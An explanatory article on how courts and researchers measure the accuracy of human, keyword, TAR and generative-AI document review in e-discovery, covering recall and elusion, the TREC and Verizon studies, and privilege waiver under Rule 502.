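# Validating AI review of privileged and sensitive documents with e-discovery methods

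## What document review is and how its accuracy is measured

Document review means going through a collection of documents and deciding which ones another party may see. It is most used in American civil lawsuits, where each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. The collections can be enormous. In one antitrust case over the sweetener aspartame, the defendants gathered the equivalent of about eighty million pages, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues. Since about 2005, software has done a growing share of the sorting, and courts have had to work out how to tell whether it sorted well. Their answers also matter to anyone outside litigation who wants an AI system to hold back medical records or personal data before a release.

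### From request to production

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set the steps for discovery in federal courts, and the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints the relevant ones. The requesting party serves a list of the items or categories of documents it wants. The producing party has 30 days to answer in writing, and must either agree to produce or give specific grounds for objecting. It then collects material from the people and systems likely to hold it, such as mailboxes and shared drives. Processing converts the files into a form that works in a review platform, a program in which lawyers search, read and tag documents. After review, the producing party hands over the documents tagged for release, which are called the production.

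Review costs more than collecting and processing documents combined. A 2012 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ahmadia and colleagues, found that review made up about 73% of the cost of an average production, compared with 19% for processing and 8% for collection. Public figures for single cases are scarce. In a Kansas suit against the aircraft manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems, the whole job cost $791,700 for 322,524 documents, or about $2.45 per document.

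The client usually supplies the documents, an outside law firm directs the review, and a specialist vendor runs the software. The work was divided this way in the events behind an August 2026 ruling by the New York federal judge Arun Subramanian, in *United States v. McDermott*, although the production there was voluntary and went to prosecutors. Arena, an investment firm, gave its outside counsel a list of search terms for privileged documents, counsel wrote instructions for applying them, and a vendor ran the searches.

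Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer is responsible for the result and must sign every discovery response. By signing, the attorney certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he or she believes the response is consistent with the rules and neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome for the case. If a certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction.

How much searching is reasonable depends on the case, because Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the case's needs. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A party to a small contract dispute therefore need not search as hard as a defendant in a billion-dollar antitrust case, and neither has to find everything. Ahmadia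 and colleagues quote a federal court in New York, which wrote in 2014 that "No one could or should expect perfection from this process." Partly for this reason, they reject the common belief that a review is complete once it has found 75% or 80% of the documents sought.

### Two questions about every document

Under Rule 26(b)(1), parties may obtain "nonprivileged matter that is relevant", which reviewers in practice apply as two labels. A document is responsive if it falls within the other side's requests. It is privileged if the producing party may withhold it anyway because it contains confidential legal advice or work prepared for litigation.

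The attorney–client privilege protects legal advice. *United States v. Heppner* (2026) gives the usual three-part definition: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must have intended to keep it confidential and actually done so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. The work-product doctrine separately protects material that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of a lawsuit. This protection is weaker, because an opponent may obtain the material by showing substantial need and an inability to get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's own opinions and theories. Reviewers commonly label both kinds of material "privileged".

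Reviewers assess responsiveness and privilege separately because they depend on different facts. Responsiveness depends on the wording of the request, so the same email may be responsive in one lawsuit and irrelevant in the next. Privilege depends on who wrote to whom, for what purpose and who else saw it. Much of that may not appear in the document, which makes privilege hard to judge for software that has only the text. Heppner, a criminal defendant, used AI to generate 31 documents in order to get legal advice. His lawyers conceded that he did so without their direction, according to Rivkin Radler's *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (2026), and the judge ruled that neither protection applied. The amount of legal analysis in a document therefore doesn't determine whether it is privileged, and a two-line email to a lawyer can be privileged when pages of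 analysis are not.

### Four ways of sorting

The traditional method is linear review, in which people read the documents one after another. Four techniques now reduce the reading or replace it.

In a keyword search, lawyers draw up a list of words and names, and the software returns every document that contains one of them or a specified combination. People read those documents and set the rest aside unread. For privilege, the list typically includes lawyers' names, law-firm addresses and phrases such as "legal advice". Anyone can understand and dispute the list, but the search matches words regardless of meaning, so it misses an email that discusses a deal under a nickname and returns a newsletter that mentions the company's lawyer.

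Technology-assisted review, or TAR, replaces the list with a trained model. The lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack supplied much of the field's vocabulary, and judges have used definitions from *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (2013) in their opinions. In the older form, TAR 1, training has a fixed end. Experts label a seed set, and the software learns which features of the language go with each label. The experts also label a separate random control set, which they use only to check the model's predictions. They add training documents until the predictions are good enough and more labels no longer help. The model then scores the whole collection once, and people read only the documents that score above a chosen cut-off.

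TAR 2, or continuous learning, has no separate training phase. Reviewers start reading, and the software retrains on their decisions as they go, usually moving the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. The team stops when almost no new responsive documents are turning up. This finds most of the responsive documents quickly, but reviewers may never see a type of document that the model scores low from the start, so Ahmadia and colleagues advise sampling the low-ranked documents from time to time.

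Generative AI review needs far fewer labelled examples. A lawyer writes instructions much like those for a human reviewer, and a language model applies them to each document, returning a label and, if asked, a reason and supporting quotations. The team tests the instructions on documents that people have labelled independently, revises them, and then runs them on all the documents. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this as TAR 1 with a different classifier, so the same tests apply. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software and benefits from this comparison. The comparison is sound for testing, since a random sample of the output can be used to measure errors whatever produced them. They also acknowledge that the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached a label, and that a change of model, instructions or document population may require new validation.

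### The measures

Suppose a party is about to produce 100,000 responsive documents, 2,000 of them privileged. It runs a privilege screen, meaning any process that flags privileged documents before release. The screen flags 4,000 documents, of which 1,900 are privileged. The party withholds all 4,000 and releases the other 96,000, including the 100 privileged documents the screen missed.

| | Privileged | Not privileged | Total |
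|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and withheld | 1,900 | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| Released | 100 | 95,900 | 96,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of all the documents sought that the process found. Here it is 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%.

*Precision* is the share of the flagged documents that the process flagged correctly: 1,900 out of 4,000, or 47.5%.

*Richness*, also called prevalence, is the share of documents in the whole collection that are of the kind sought. If 2,000 out of 100,000 documents are of that kind, richness is 2%. It depends on the documents, so a better screen does not change it.

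*Elusion* is the share of unflagged documents that the process should have flagged, which here is 100 out of 96,000, or 0.10%. In a privilege screen, the party releases the unflagged documents, so elusion is also the *disclosure rate*, the share of released documents that are privileged.

Plain accuracy, the share of all documents labelled correctly, is close to useless here because a screen that flagged nothing would score 98% and release every privileged document. The screen in the example labelled 97,800 documents correctly, or 97.8%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, avoids this problem and comes to 0.63 in the example. But it gives equal weight to releasing a privileged document and needlessly withholding one, and few litigants would consider those errors equally serious.

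People often misread elusion as the reverse of recall, as if 0.10% elusion meant 99.9% recall. The denominators differ. Ahmadia and colleagues give the case of a million documents, 10% of them responsive, where a review discards 900,000 and 5% of the discards turn out to be responsive. Those 5% are 45,000 documents out of 100,000, so recall is only 55%. The relation for a privilege screen is:

disclosure rate = richness × (1 − recall) ÷ share of documents released

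In the running example, the disclosure rate is 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 0.96, or 0.10%. If the collection had held only 200 privileged documents and the screen, again flagging 4,000, had caught 100 of them, the disclosure rate would still be 0.10%, even though the screen would have missed half of the privileged documents. A low disclosure rate can result from a good screen or from a collection with few privileged documents.

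When a party mistakenly releases privileged documents, courts look at the disclosure rate. In the McDermott case, Arena wanted to measure its mistaken releases as a share of its whole collection, which gave 2.42%. Judge Subramanian measured them as a share of the documents produced, which gave 24%. Grossman, the opposing side's expert, said the rate is usually "well below one percent" when a party samples and checks properly. That was one expert's experience, offered for one side, but the judge relied on it. A rate of 0.10% is good by that standard, but in a production of 100,000 documents it still gives the opposing side 100 privileged ones.

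In a real review, nobody knows the true totals, so lawyers label a random sample and use it to estimate them, with a margin of error. Another lawyer might disagree with some of the labels.

### Who a miss harms

If the table described a search for responsive documents, with 2,000 to find and 100 missed, those 100 would stay on the producing party's servers. The requesting party would not know they existed, and one of them might be the email that would have won its case. The producing party would lose nothing by the miss and might well gain, which is why requesting parties press for disclosure of the method and for tests of the result. False alarms in such a search mostly waste reading time or send the opponent irrelevant documents.

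In a privilege review, the 100 missed documents go straight to the opponent, so the party that made the mistake bears the harm. The documents may contain a lawyer's frank account of the weak points in the client's case. The client may also lose the right to withhold them, although Rule 502, a 2008 evidence rule, softened the consequences. The 2,100 false alarms are responsive and not privileged, so the requesting party had a right to them but will never see them unless somebody looks again.

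The producing party's lawyers can find and release the 2,100 wrongly flagged documents by reading all 4,000 flagged ones, which are 4% of the collection. This won't catch the 100 missed documents, which are among the 96,000 unflagged ones. To find those, someone has to sample the 96,000 before they are produced.

The producing party has good reason to take that sample but much less reason to reread the flagged documents. It can always lower its disclosure rate by flagging more, and a screen that flagged all 100,000 documents would have perfect recall and disclose nothing. Good recall on privilege therefore doesn't protect the requesting party from wrongful withholding, so that party needs some other protection.

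### The privilege log

A privilege log lists what a party has withheld and why. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds otherwise discoverable material as privileged must say so expressly and, without revealing the protected content, describe the material well enough for the other side to assess the claim. The rules do not prescribe a log, as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) points out, but logs remain the main way of complying.

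The rules also don't fix what a log must contain. According to the 1993 committee note on the requirement, quoted in the Boston Bar Association's *Revamping Privilege Logging*, a detailed entry for each document may suit a few withheld items but be unduly burdensome for a great many. Michael Berman (2026) counts at least five types of log in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*. The traditional log describes every document. A metadata log lists fields that software can extract, such as sender, recipient and date, and a "metadata plus" log adds to those fields. A categorical log describes groups of documents together, and the newer certification log relies on a certification by counsel. Logs that take less work to prepare give the opponent less information for assessing privilege claims. Sender and date may show that a lawyer was on an email, but not whether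 anyone was asking for legal advice.

Logging is still expensive. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, called it in 2016 "arguably the most burdensome and time consuming task a litigant faces" in producing documents. Berman warns that a party can lose the privilege altogether if its log is late or gives too little detail. The Supreme Court (2025) amended Rules 16 and 26, effective December 1, 2025, to require parties to set out at the start of a case when and how they will describe what they withhold. The committee behind the change was worried that logs arriving near the end of discovery leave little time to dispute them.

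If the parties cannot settle a dispute over an entry, a judge can read the document in private. The *Estuary Transit District 2026.08.14 Order on Motion to Compel* (2026) upheld the privilege claims on seven documents that the judge had read this way. The judge had not read another 113 challenged documents. The order directed a senior member of the defendants' litigation team to review each of these within a week and certify having done so, and gave the defendants a further week to produce any whose privilege claims were unjustified.

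## Human review and keyword search are measured, 1985 to 2011

The remedy in the Estuary order, a second reading by a senior member of the legal team, reflects lawyers' long-held assumption that careful reading is the standard other methods must meet. Lawyers have also long accepted a good list of search words as a shortcut. Between 1985 and 2011, researchers measured both methods and found that each missed a great deal.

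The software in these studies is long out of date, so the results don't show how well a current system performs. They are still useful as evidence of the human baseline, because a claim that an AI system reviews documents as well as lawyers means little until someone has measured how well the lawyers do. The studies tested only review for responsiveness; a test of privilege review came later.

### What keyword searches missed

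*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested IBM's STAIRS, a full-text keyword search system, on the documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case and the system turned them into queries. The lawyers rated the retrieved documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. They had said at the start that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level.

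Precision could be calculated directly from the lawyers' ratings. Recall was harder to measure because it depended on relevant documents that nobody had retrieved. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of all the unretrieved documents would have contained too few relevant ones to give a usable estimate. Blair and Maron selected parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents and sampled at random within those parts. The lawyers rated the samples without knowing that the documents had not been retrieved. Relevant documents outside the sampled parts were not counted, so the recall figures are upper limits.

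Across the 40 requests measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The other 11 requests served as checks on the method. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth. They could not have noticed the shortfall from their search results, because most of the documents they saw were relevant and the missing ones did not appear.

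The main cause was that people used different words for the same event. The lawsuit concerned an accident, and critics of what had happened called it an "accident", while people who were personally involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 others that retrieved more relevant documents.

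Narrowing a query made it miss more relevant documents. A single common word could return thousands of documents, so searchers required several words to appear together. Each word then had to occur to the searcher and appear in the document. For a five-word query, if each of these ten events has a probability of 0.7, the search finds 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. This calculation illustrates the problem but does not predict a particular result, because it assumes the events are independent and words in real documents are not.

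The computer scientist Salton (1986) objected that the searchers could have found more relevant documents by broadening their queries or using the system's ranking feature, though they would also have retrieved more irrelevant ones. That is probably true, but the lawyers had no reason to read through more irrelevant documents when they thought they were done. A better reason for caution is that the study covered only one lawsuit, one system and two lawyers. It took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, so few people could repeat it.

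### The TREC Legal Track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an annual event where research teams test search methods on shared collections. In 2006 TREC added a Legal Track, which at first used almost seven million scanned documents from litigation against tobacco companies. Automatic searches performed poorly in the tasks that scored them. In 2009 the best automatic system averaged an F1 score of only 0.21, even though teams had hundreds of labelled examples for each request (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, 2009).

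The Interactive task came closer to a real production. The organisers wrote a mock complaint and a set of document requests, which TREC calls topics. For each request, a senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, decided what counted as responsive. Each team could question that lawyer for up to ten hours and then classified the entire collection. In 2009, eleven teams, eight of them commercial, worked on 569,034 email messages from the collapsed energy company Enron. The subjects of the seven requests ranged from structured commodity deals to fantasy football.

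Nobody could read half a million messages for every request, so the organisers sampled them. They grouped the messages by which teams had selected them (five teams, for example, gave 32 possible groups) and sampled most heavily from messages that at least one team had selected. Law students, other volunteers and staff of professional review firms then labelled the samples using written guidelines. Each team could appeal any label it thought wrong, and the Topic Authority made the final decision.

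These appeals are now the most useful part of the exercise because they exposed human reviewers' errors. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, counted the results across all seven requests. The Topic Authorities overturned 1,552 of the 5,386 "responsive" labels (28.8%) and 1,100 of the 41,913 "non-responsive" labels (2.6%). Although the second figure, the elusion rate, is low, those 1,100 documents made up 22% of all sampled documents finally labelled responsive.

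The results varied greatly by request. The Topic Authority overturned 2.5% of the "responsive" labels for the request on football and 54% for the one on energy schedules and bids.

Appeals only correct labels that somebody challenges. On the request about contacts with financial analysts, the teams appealed so little that Hedin and colleagues called the scores unreliable. On another request, a reviewer marked 64% of a batch responsive while colleagues averaged 9%, apparently after misunderstanding the assignment, and the organisers threw the batch out. Excluding the financial analysts request, the teams' recall ranged from 2.9% to 86.5%, so using software did not guarantee a good search.

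### A merger review done twice

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used the full results of a real review, which researchers rarely get. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents for an antitrust investigation. For about four months, 225 attorneys worked seven days a week to review 1.6 million items. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

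About two years later, two new teams of five experienced reviewers relabelled the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. The original attorneys had marked 488 of them responsive. Team A marked 1,209, including 238 of the original 488, and Team B marked 1,438, including 263 of the 488. Each team therefore rejected roughly half of the documents the original attorneys had chosen and added around a thousand others.

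The new teams also disagreed with each other on 1,487 documents. Oot, a co-author and senior Verizon litigator, settled those disagreements without seeing the original decisions. Under the reconciled labels, 955 documents were responsive, including only 216 of the 488 that the original review had marked responsive.

The measured accuracy of the $13.6 million review depends on which labels are treated as correct. If the reconciled labels are correct, the review found 216 of 955 responsive documents, a recall of 23%. If the original labels are correct, the review was perfect, and the new reviewers found 44% of the responsive documents even after reconciliation. Roitblat and colleagues declined to choose because, they argued, human judgments vary too much to show which documents are truly relevant.

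They also ran two commercial classification systems on the collection. Against the original labels, the systems had recall of 46% and 53%, and the human teams 49% and 54%. Precision was 27% and 29% for the systems and 20% and 18% for the teams. They concluded that machine classification was no less accurate than another human review. The conclusion is fair, but the original labels were a weak standard, and one of the systems had learned partly from the reconciled labels.

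### Overlap, and why it limits recall

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers by *overlap*, also called the Jaccard index. Overlap is the number of documents both reviewers mark responsive, divided by the number at least one of them marks responsive.

Suppose lawyers A and B review the same 100 documents. Each marks 10 as responsive, and 6 of those are the same. Together they marked 14 different documents, so their overlap is 6 out of 14, or 43%. They still agree on 92 of the 100 documents, because both rejected 86. When few documents are responsive, the agreement rate can therefore be high even if reviewers disagree about which ones are responsive. Verizon's new teams agreed with each other on 70% of the sample, but their overlap was 28%, as Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated from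 the published counts. Each team's overlap with the original attorneys was only about 16%.

Now treat A's labels as the answer key. B found 6 of A's 10 documents and also marked 4 that A rejected, so B scores 60% on both recall and precision. B may have been as careful as A. A program that reproduced B's decisions exactly would score 60% too, and a program that scored 95% would have copied A closely, A's mistakes included. Overlap and the F1 score are in fact the same information in different forms:

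overlap = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.6 corresponds to an overlap of 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 43%. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, whose work Grossman and Cormack cite, found overlaps of 42% to 49% among professional assessors in an earlier TREC exercise. She concluded that about 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for any search system, because people did no better when graded against one another.

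The answer key can affect measured recall more than the reviewer does. Team A's recall was 49% against the original Verizon labels and 77% against the reconciled ones, for the same decisions. The 77% figure is somewhat generous because the reconciled labels came partly from Team A.

The same expert may judge a document differently at different times. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, list published overlaps of 60% to 81% between one expert's judgments on separate occasions. The professional reviewers in their list overlapped by 16% to 35%, and an expert and contract lawyers overlapped by 32% in a 2026 test of a language model. Blair and Maron's two lawyers were an exception, with almost perfect consistency when they rated the same documents again.

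### Software-assisted teams against the TREC reviewers

In a 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack challenged the belief that having people read every document is the most reliable method. From the TREC 2009 data, they chose five efforts by two teams. H5, a legal search firm, wrote large numbers of narrow queries and refined them against samples. The University of Waterloo combined searching with a learning program first developed to filter spam. Across the five efforts, people read an average of 1.9% of the collection per request.

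For comparison, they took the labels TREC's own first-pass reviewers had assigned before any appeal and estimated how those reviewers would have done on the whole collection. They scored both sides against the final labels.

| Request | Team | Recall, team | Recall, manual | Precision, team | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
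| Accounting-rule transactions | Waterloo | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Document destruction | H5 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams' advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. Their advantage in average recall was not statistically significant, and manual reviewers had higher estimated recall on two of the five requests. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the article's title, namely that two software-assisted processes found about as many relevant documents as manual reviewers, perhaps more, with far fewer false positives and a small fraction of the reading.

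One objection to the comparison is that Grossman and Cormack picked two teams out of eleven because they expected those teams to make the best case, and they already knew that the teams' submissions were the best for their requests. They corrected the significance tests by multiplying the p-values by eleven. This accounts for the chance that a team did well by luck, but it doesn't make the two teams typical, and Grossman and Cormack acknowledged that not all such reviews are equally good.

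The comparison was also not fully independent. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the document-destruction request (listed in Hedin and colleagues), so she had made the final decisions on the labels the article used to score H5. H5 had used more than half of its ten hours with her. It appealed 234 of its 240 disagreements with the first-pass reviewers and won 200. This kind of appeal system favours a team that has learned how the judge thinks. The advantage is partly legitimate, because a real review team is supposed to learn how its supervising lawyer thinks.

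Sampling also made the prepay results uncertain, because each sampled message from the pile that no team had selected represented about 290 others. If the manual reviewers mistakenly labeled a few of those sampled messages "responsive", their estimated precision could fall sharply, which helps explain the 5.0%. With so few messages sampled from that pile, the margin of error for Waterloo's recall on the same request ran from 48% to 100%.

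Some of the biases made the human reviewers look more accurate. The samples held a higher share of responsive documents than the full collection, where Grossman and Cormack suspected that tired reviewers would have missed more. A reviewer's mistake also counted as correct if a team failed to appeal it.

The result also doesn't show that a machine can work unsupervised. People read every document that Waterloo submitted, and the software was mostly used to select documents for them to read.

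### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Whether a low recall figure reflects bad work depends on why reviewers disagree. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents on destruction and football that professional reviewers had rejected and the Topic Authority had accepted. They judged 65% to be plain errors, attributed 31% to misreading the guidelines, and called only 4% debatable. In one plain error, an employee wrote of "shredding 'till 11am", and the reviewer marked the email as unrelated to shredding. In a 2012 article, they examined a random sample of TREC documents whose labels had been reversed and found more than 90% clear-cut.

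The same article describes a game in which eleven people prominent in e-discovery judged, without a ruler, which of 25 printed T's were taller than they were wide. They gave nine different answers, although measuring would have settled every case, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no right answer.

Others thought there was often no single correct answer about whether a document was relevant. Barnett and Godjevac had seven groups review the same documents. Agreement between pairs of groups ranged from 66% to 85%, and no group was clearly better than the rest. TREC's 2008 Topic Authorities, quoted by Roitblat and colleagues, wrote that lawyers draw the line on relevance differently depending on the opponent and the matter.

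Both views can be right. Once a senior lawyer has written down what counts as responsive, most departures from that definition are probably mistakes, although Grossman and Cormack did the grading themselves in both articles. But another lawyer could reasonably have chosen a wider or narrower definition. A report of recall therefore needs to name the person whose labels it uses and explain how disputed labels were settled. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether 75% recall reflects a poor review or one that matched a careful colleague as closely as most lawyers would.

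## Mistaken release of privileged documents and Rule 502, 1985 to 2017

When reviewers miss a privileged document and the opponent receives it, a judge may have to decide whether the client has lost the right to withhold it. Until 2008 the answer depended heavily on which court heard the case.

### Three rules for the same mistake

Under the strictest rule, any disclosure waived the privilege, even if it was accidental. The federal appeals court in Washington applied this rule in *In re Sealed Case* (1989), where Judge Silberman wrote that a company that wanted the privilege had to treat its confidential communications with lawyers "like jewels". A grand jury was investigating a defence contractor for possible tax evasion, and the company withheld six documents that recorded its lawyers' advice. Its chief accounting officer had already given one of them to a government auditor during a routine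 check of travel expenses, which the company called "a bureaucratic error". The court found at least a partial waiver and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide how far it reached.

Under this rule, taking precautions did not prevent waiver. In *Wichita Land & Cattle Co. v. American Federal Bank* (1992), the law firm Steptoe stressed its efforts to protect the privilege, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the rule anyway. The D.C. Bar, which regulates Washington's lawyers, did not see how anyone could forbid the receiving lawyer to use what he or she had read. Mistakenly releasing one memo could also waive the privilege for everything on the same subject.

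A few courts went to the other extreme and held that a mistaken disclosure never waives the privilege. According to a 2001 summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, these courts reasoned that only the client can waive the privilege, so a lawyer's mistake cannot. This rule protected clients from their lawyers' carelessness but gave lawyers little reason to prevent mistakes.

Most courts weighed the circumstances. The New York federal judge Sweet, in *Lois Sportswear, U.S.A., Inc. v. Levi Strauss & Co.* (1985), named the factors that later courts repeated:

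- how reasonable the precautions were
- how long the party took to correct the error
- the scope of the discovery
- the extent of the disclosure
- fairness, weighed against the care or negligence with which the party had guarded the privilege

Levi Strauss let its opponent's lawyer inspect about 16,000 pages at its offices. Two paralegals had been given one day to select them from more than 30,000 pages, and an in-house lawyer had gone through a sample of the files with them to show what to remove. The opposing lawyer asked for copies of about 3,000 pages. Before sending them, Levi Strauss's litigation lawyers noticed that 22 of the documents were privileged. Judge Sweet let the company keep the privilege "by a narrow margin". He noted that neither paralegal had given evidence of looking for privileged documents, but that 22 documents among so many pages looked like a mistake.

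### Why reading every page stopped working

Two paralegals could sort Levi's files in a day because they were paper and filled only a few boxes. Email made collections far larger. In a 2005 Maryland case, *Hopson v. City of Baltimore*, Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm wrote that electronic discovery might cover "millions of documents", and that a record-by-record privilege review could cost far more than the case justified. Verizon paid $8.50 a document for its merger review. At that rate, reviewing a million documents would cost $8.5 million.

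The law of waiver made the problem worse. If releasing one privileged email by mistake could waive privilege for every communication on the same subject, lawyers could not safely accept even a small error rate, so parties paid for exhaustive reading in cases that did not warrant it. Some parties instead agreed to return each other's privileged documents, but these clawback agreements did not bind outsiders, and Grimm warned in *Hopson* that a court might find waiver despite one. Other lawyers turned to keyword lists, and the first detailed ruling on how to test an automated privilege screen concerned one of these lists.

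### Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe

Grimm (2008) is the ruling in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.* The two sides' computer experts had agreed on nearly five pages of search terms for finding responsive files. None of the terms was meant to find privileged documents, so the defendants had to screen for those themselves.

In March 2007 their lawyers told the court that reading each document for privilege would cause needless delay and expense, and they asked Grimm to approve a clawback agreement. He asked for details of the burden. Another judge then extended discovery by four months, and the lawyers withdrew the request, saying they now had time to review the documents one by one.

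Their review fell short of that. Their computer expert found 4.9 gigabytes of searchable files and 33.7 gigabytes of unsearchable ones. She ran about seventy keywords, drawn up by Mark Pappas, one of the defendants, and two lawyers, over the searchable files. Another lawyer read the files that the keywords flagged, and the other searchable files apparently went to the plaintiff unread. For the unsearchable files, Pappas and the lawyer checked page titles and read a document in full only if its title suggested privilege.

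Victor Stanley's lawyers soon found documents that looked privileged, set them aside and told the defendants. They did the same each time they found more, until the total reached 165. The defendants implied that these had slipped through the title check, which they had rushed because of the deadline. Victor Stanley replied that all 165 were text, and that its expert had searched the text files in about an hour with an ordinary desktop tool.

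Grimm found waiver on either account. The defendants had to prove that their precautions were reasonable, but they had not told him which keywords they used, why they chose them, or what qualified Pappas and the lawyers to design a search. They also had not said whether the search combined terms or matched single words, or whether anyone had checked the results. He wrote that "the only prudent way to test the reliability of the keyword search" was to sample both the documents it had flagged and those it had not flagged. The sample of unflagged documents measures the disclosure rate.

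The other factors also went against the defendants. The disclosures were numerous and included many exchanges with lawyers. The plaintiff discovered the error about a week after the production. The defendants could not blame time pressure, because they had given up an agreement that would have protected them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum and Order* (2008) also advised future litigants to have qualified people plan the search and test how it was carried out, and to be ready to explain their choice of method and show that it suited the task. The court said that following the Sedona Conference's search guidelines would "go a long way" towards convincing a court.

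Grimm did not say how large the sample should be or how many missed documents would be too many. The figure of 165 is a poor measure of how badly the keywords failed. Grimm read the documents and found that many were not privileged, including photographs of benches and other products and an email from the plaintiff's own lawyer. He assumed for the sake of argument that all 165 qualified. He added that lawyers often claim too much privilege, and that judges who read withheld documents commonly find that far fewer are privileged than the party claimed. A test that treats such claims as the correct answers would include those errors.

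In June 2008 the law firm Paul Weiss observed that the ruling would do little to reassure lawyers who feared having to hire experts to defend their searches. Explaining a complex search may well take an expert, but having a lawyer read a random sample of the unflagged documents is a much smaller job, and the defendants had not done this.

### Rule 502(b), element by element

Grimm mentioned in a footnote that a proposed evidence rule was pending in Congress. *Advisory Committee on Federal Evidence Rules to Consider New Rule Codifying Waiver* (2006), a post on the law firm K&L Gates's blog eDiscovery Law, had reported that the judges' rules committee was considering the rule in response to the prohibitive cost of privilege review. Courts cannot change privilege law through ordinary rule-making, so the proposal needed an Act of Congress, which became law on September 19, 2008.

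Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how far a waiver can spread. Disclosing one document waives privilege for others only if the waiver was intentional, the documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. A party that releases a document by mistake can therefore lose privilege over that document but not over the rest of the file. The committee's explanatory note expressly rejects the contrary result in *In re Sealed Case*.

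Under Rule 502(b), a disclosure made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency does not waive the privilege in federal or state court if the holder meets three conditions.

*The disclosure was inadvertent.* The rule does not define the word.

Most disputes are about whether the holder took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure. The note lists the *Lois* factors as a guide and adds others, including the number of documents and the time constraints for production. A short deadline can therefore excuse a lighter review, though *Victor Stanley* suggests that judges will have little sympathy for a party that turned down more protection. Under the note, a party that uses "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" to screen for privilege may, depending on the circumstances, have taken reasonable steps. The note sets no accuracy level and does not mention testing, so judges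 have relied on *Victor Stanley* when requiring a sample.

*The holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.* Under the note, a party need not recheck its production after sending it but must follow up on any obvious sign of a mistake. Grimm had been stricter, counting against the defendants the week in which they noticed nothing.

The *Lois* test let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weak one on another, but a party must meet every condition of Rule 502(b) to avoid waiver, as Subramanian explained in the 2026 McDermott ruling.

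The third condition refers to a clawback procedure in the civil rules, Rule 26(b)(5)(B). The producing party notifies the recipient that a document is privileged and gives the basis for the claim. The recipient must promptly return, sequester or destroy the document, must try to retrieve any copies it has passed on, and may not use the document until the dispute is settled. The recipient can give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling. As Moore, Patterson and colleagues (2009) explained in an article for litigators, this is only a procedure for claiming privilege after production and does not decide whether the privilege survived.

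Lorman's *A Trap for the Unwary* (2010) describes *United States v. Sensient Colors*, a 2009 New Jersey case in which the parties had agreed on a discovery plan under the civil rules. The magistrate judge ruled that the plan did not protect the government from waiver, because Rule 502 governed that question.

### Orders under Rule 502(d)

Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order that disclosure connected with the case before it does not waive privilege or work-product protection. The order binds all other federal and state courts, including in lawsuits brought by people who were not parties to the case. Under Rule 502(e), a private agreement about the effect of disclosure binds only the parties who made it unless a court puts it into an order.

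Under the note, an order may go further than part (b) and require the return of documents "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party". It may also allow a "quick peek", in which the opponent looks through documents and says which ones it wants before anyone reviews them for privilege. In 2012 the Washington magistrate judge John Facciola even let a party hand over privileged material on purpose, as Crowell & Moring's *Court Invokes FRE 502(d) to Permit Intentional Production of Privileged Materials* (2012) reports. He was dismayed that the party had only just discovered a rule that might have avoided two years of litigation.

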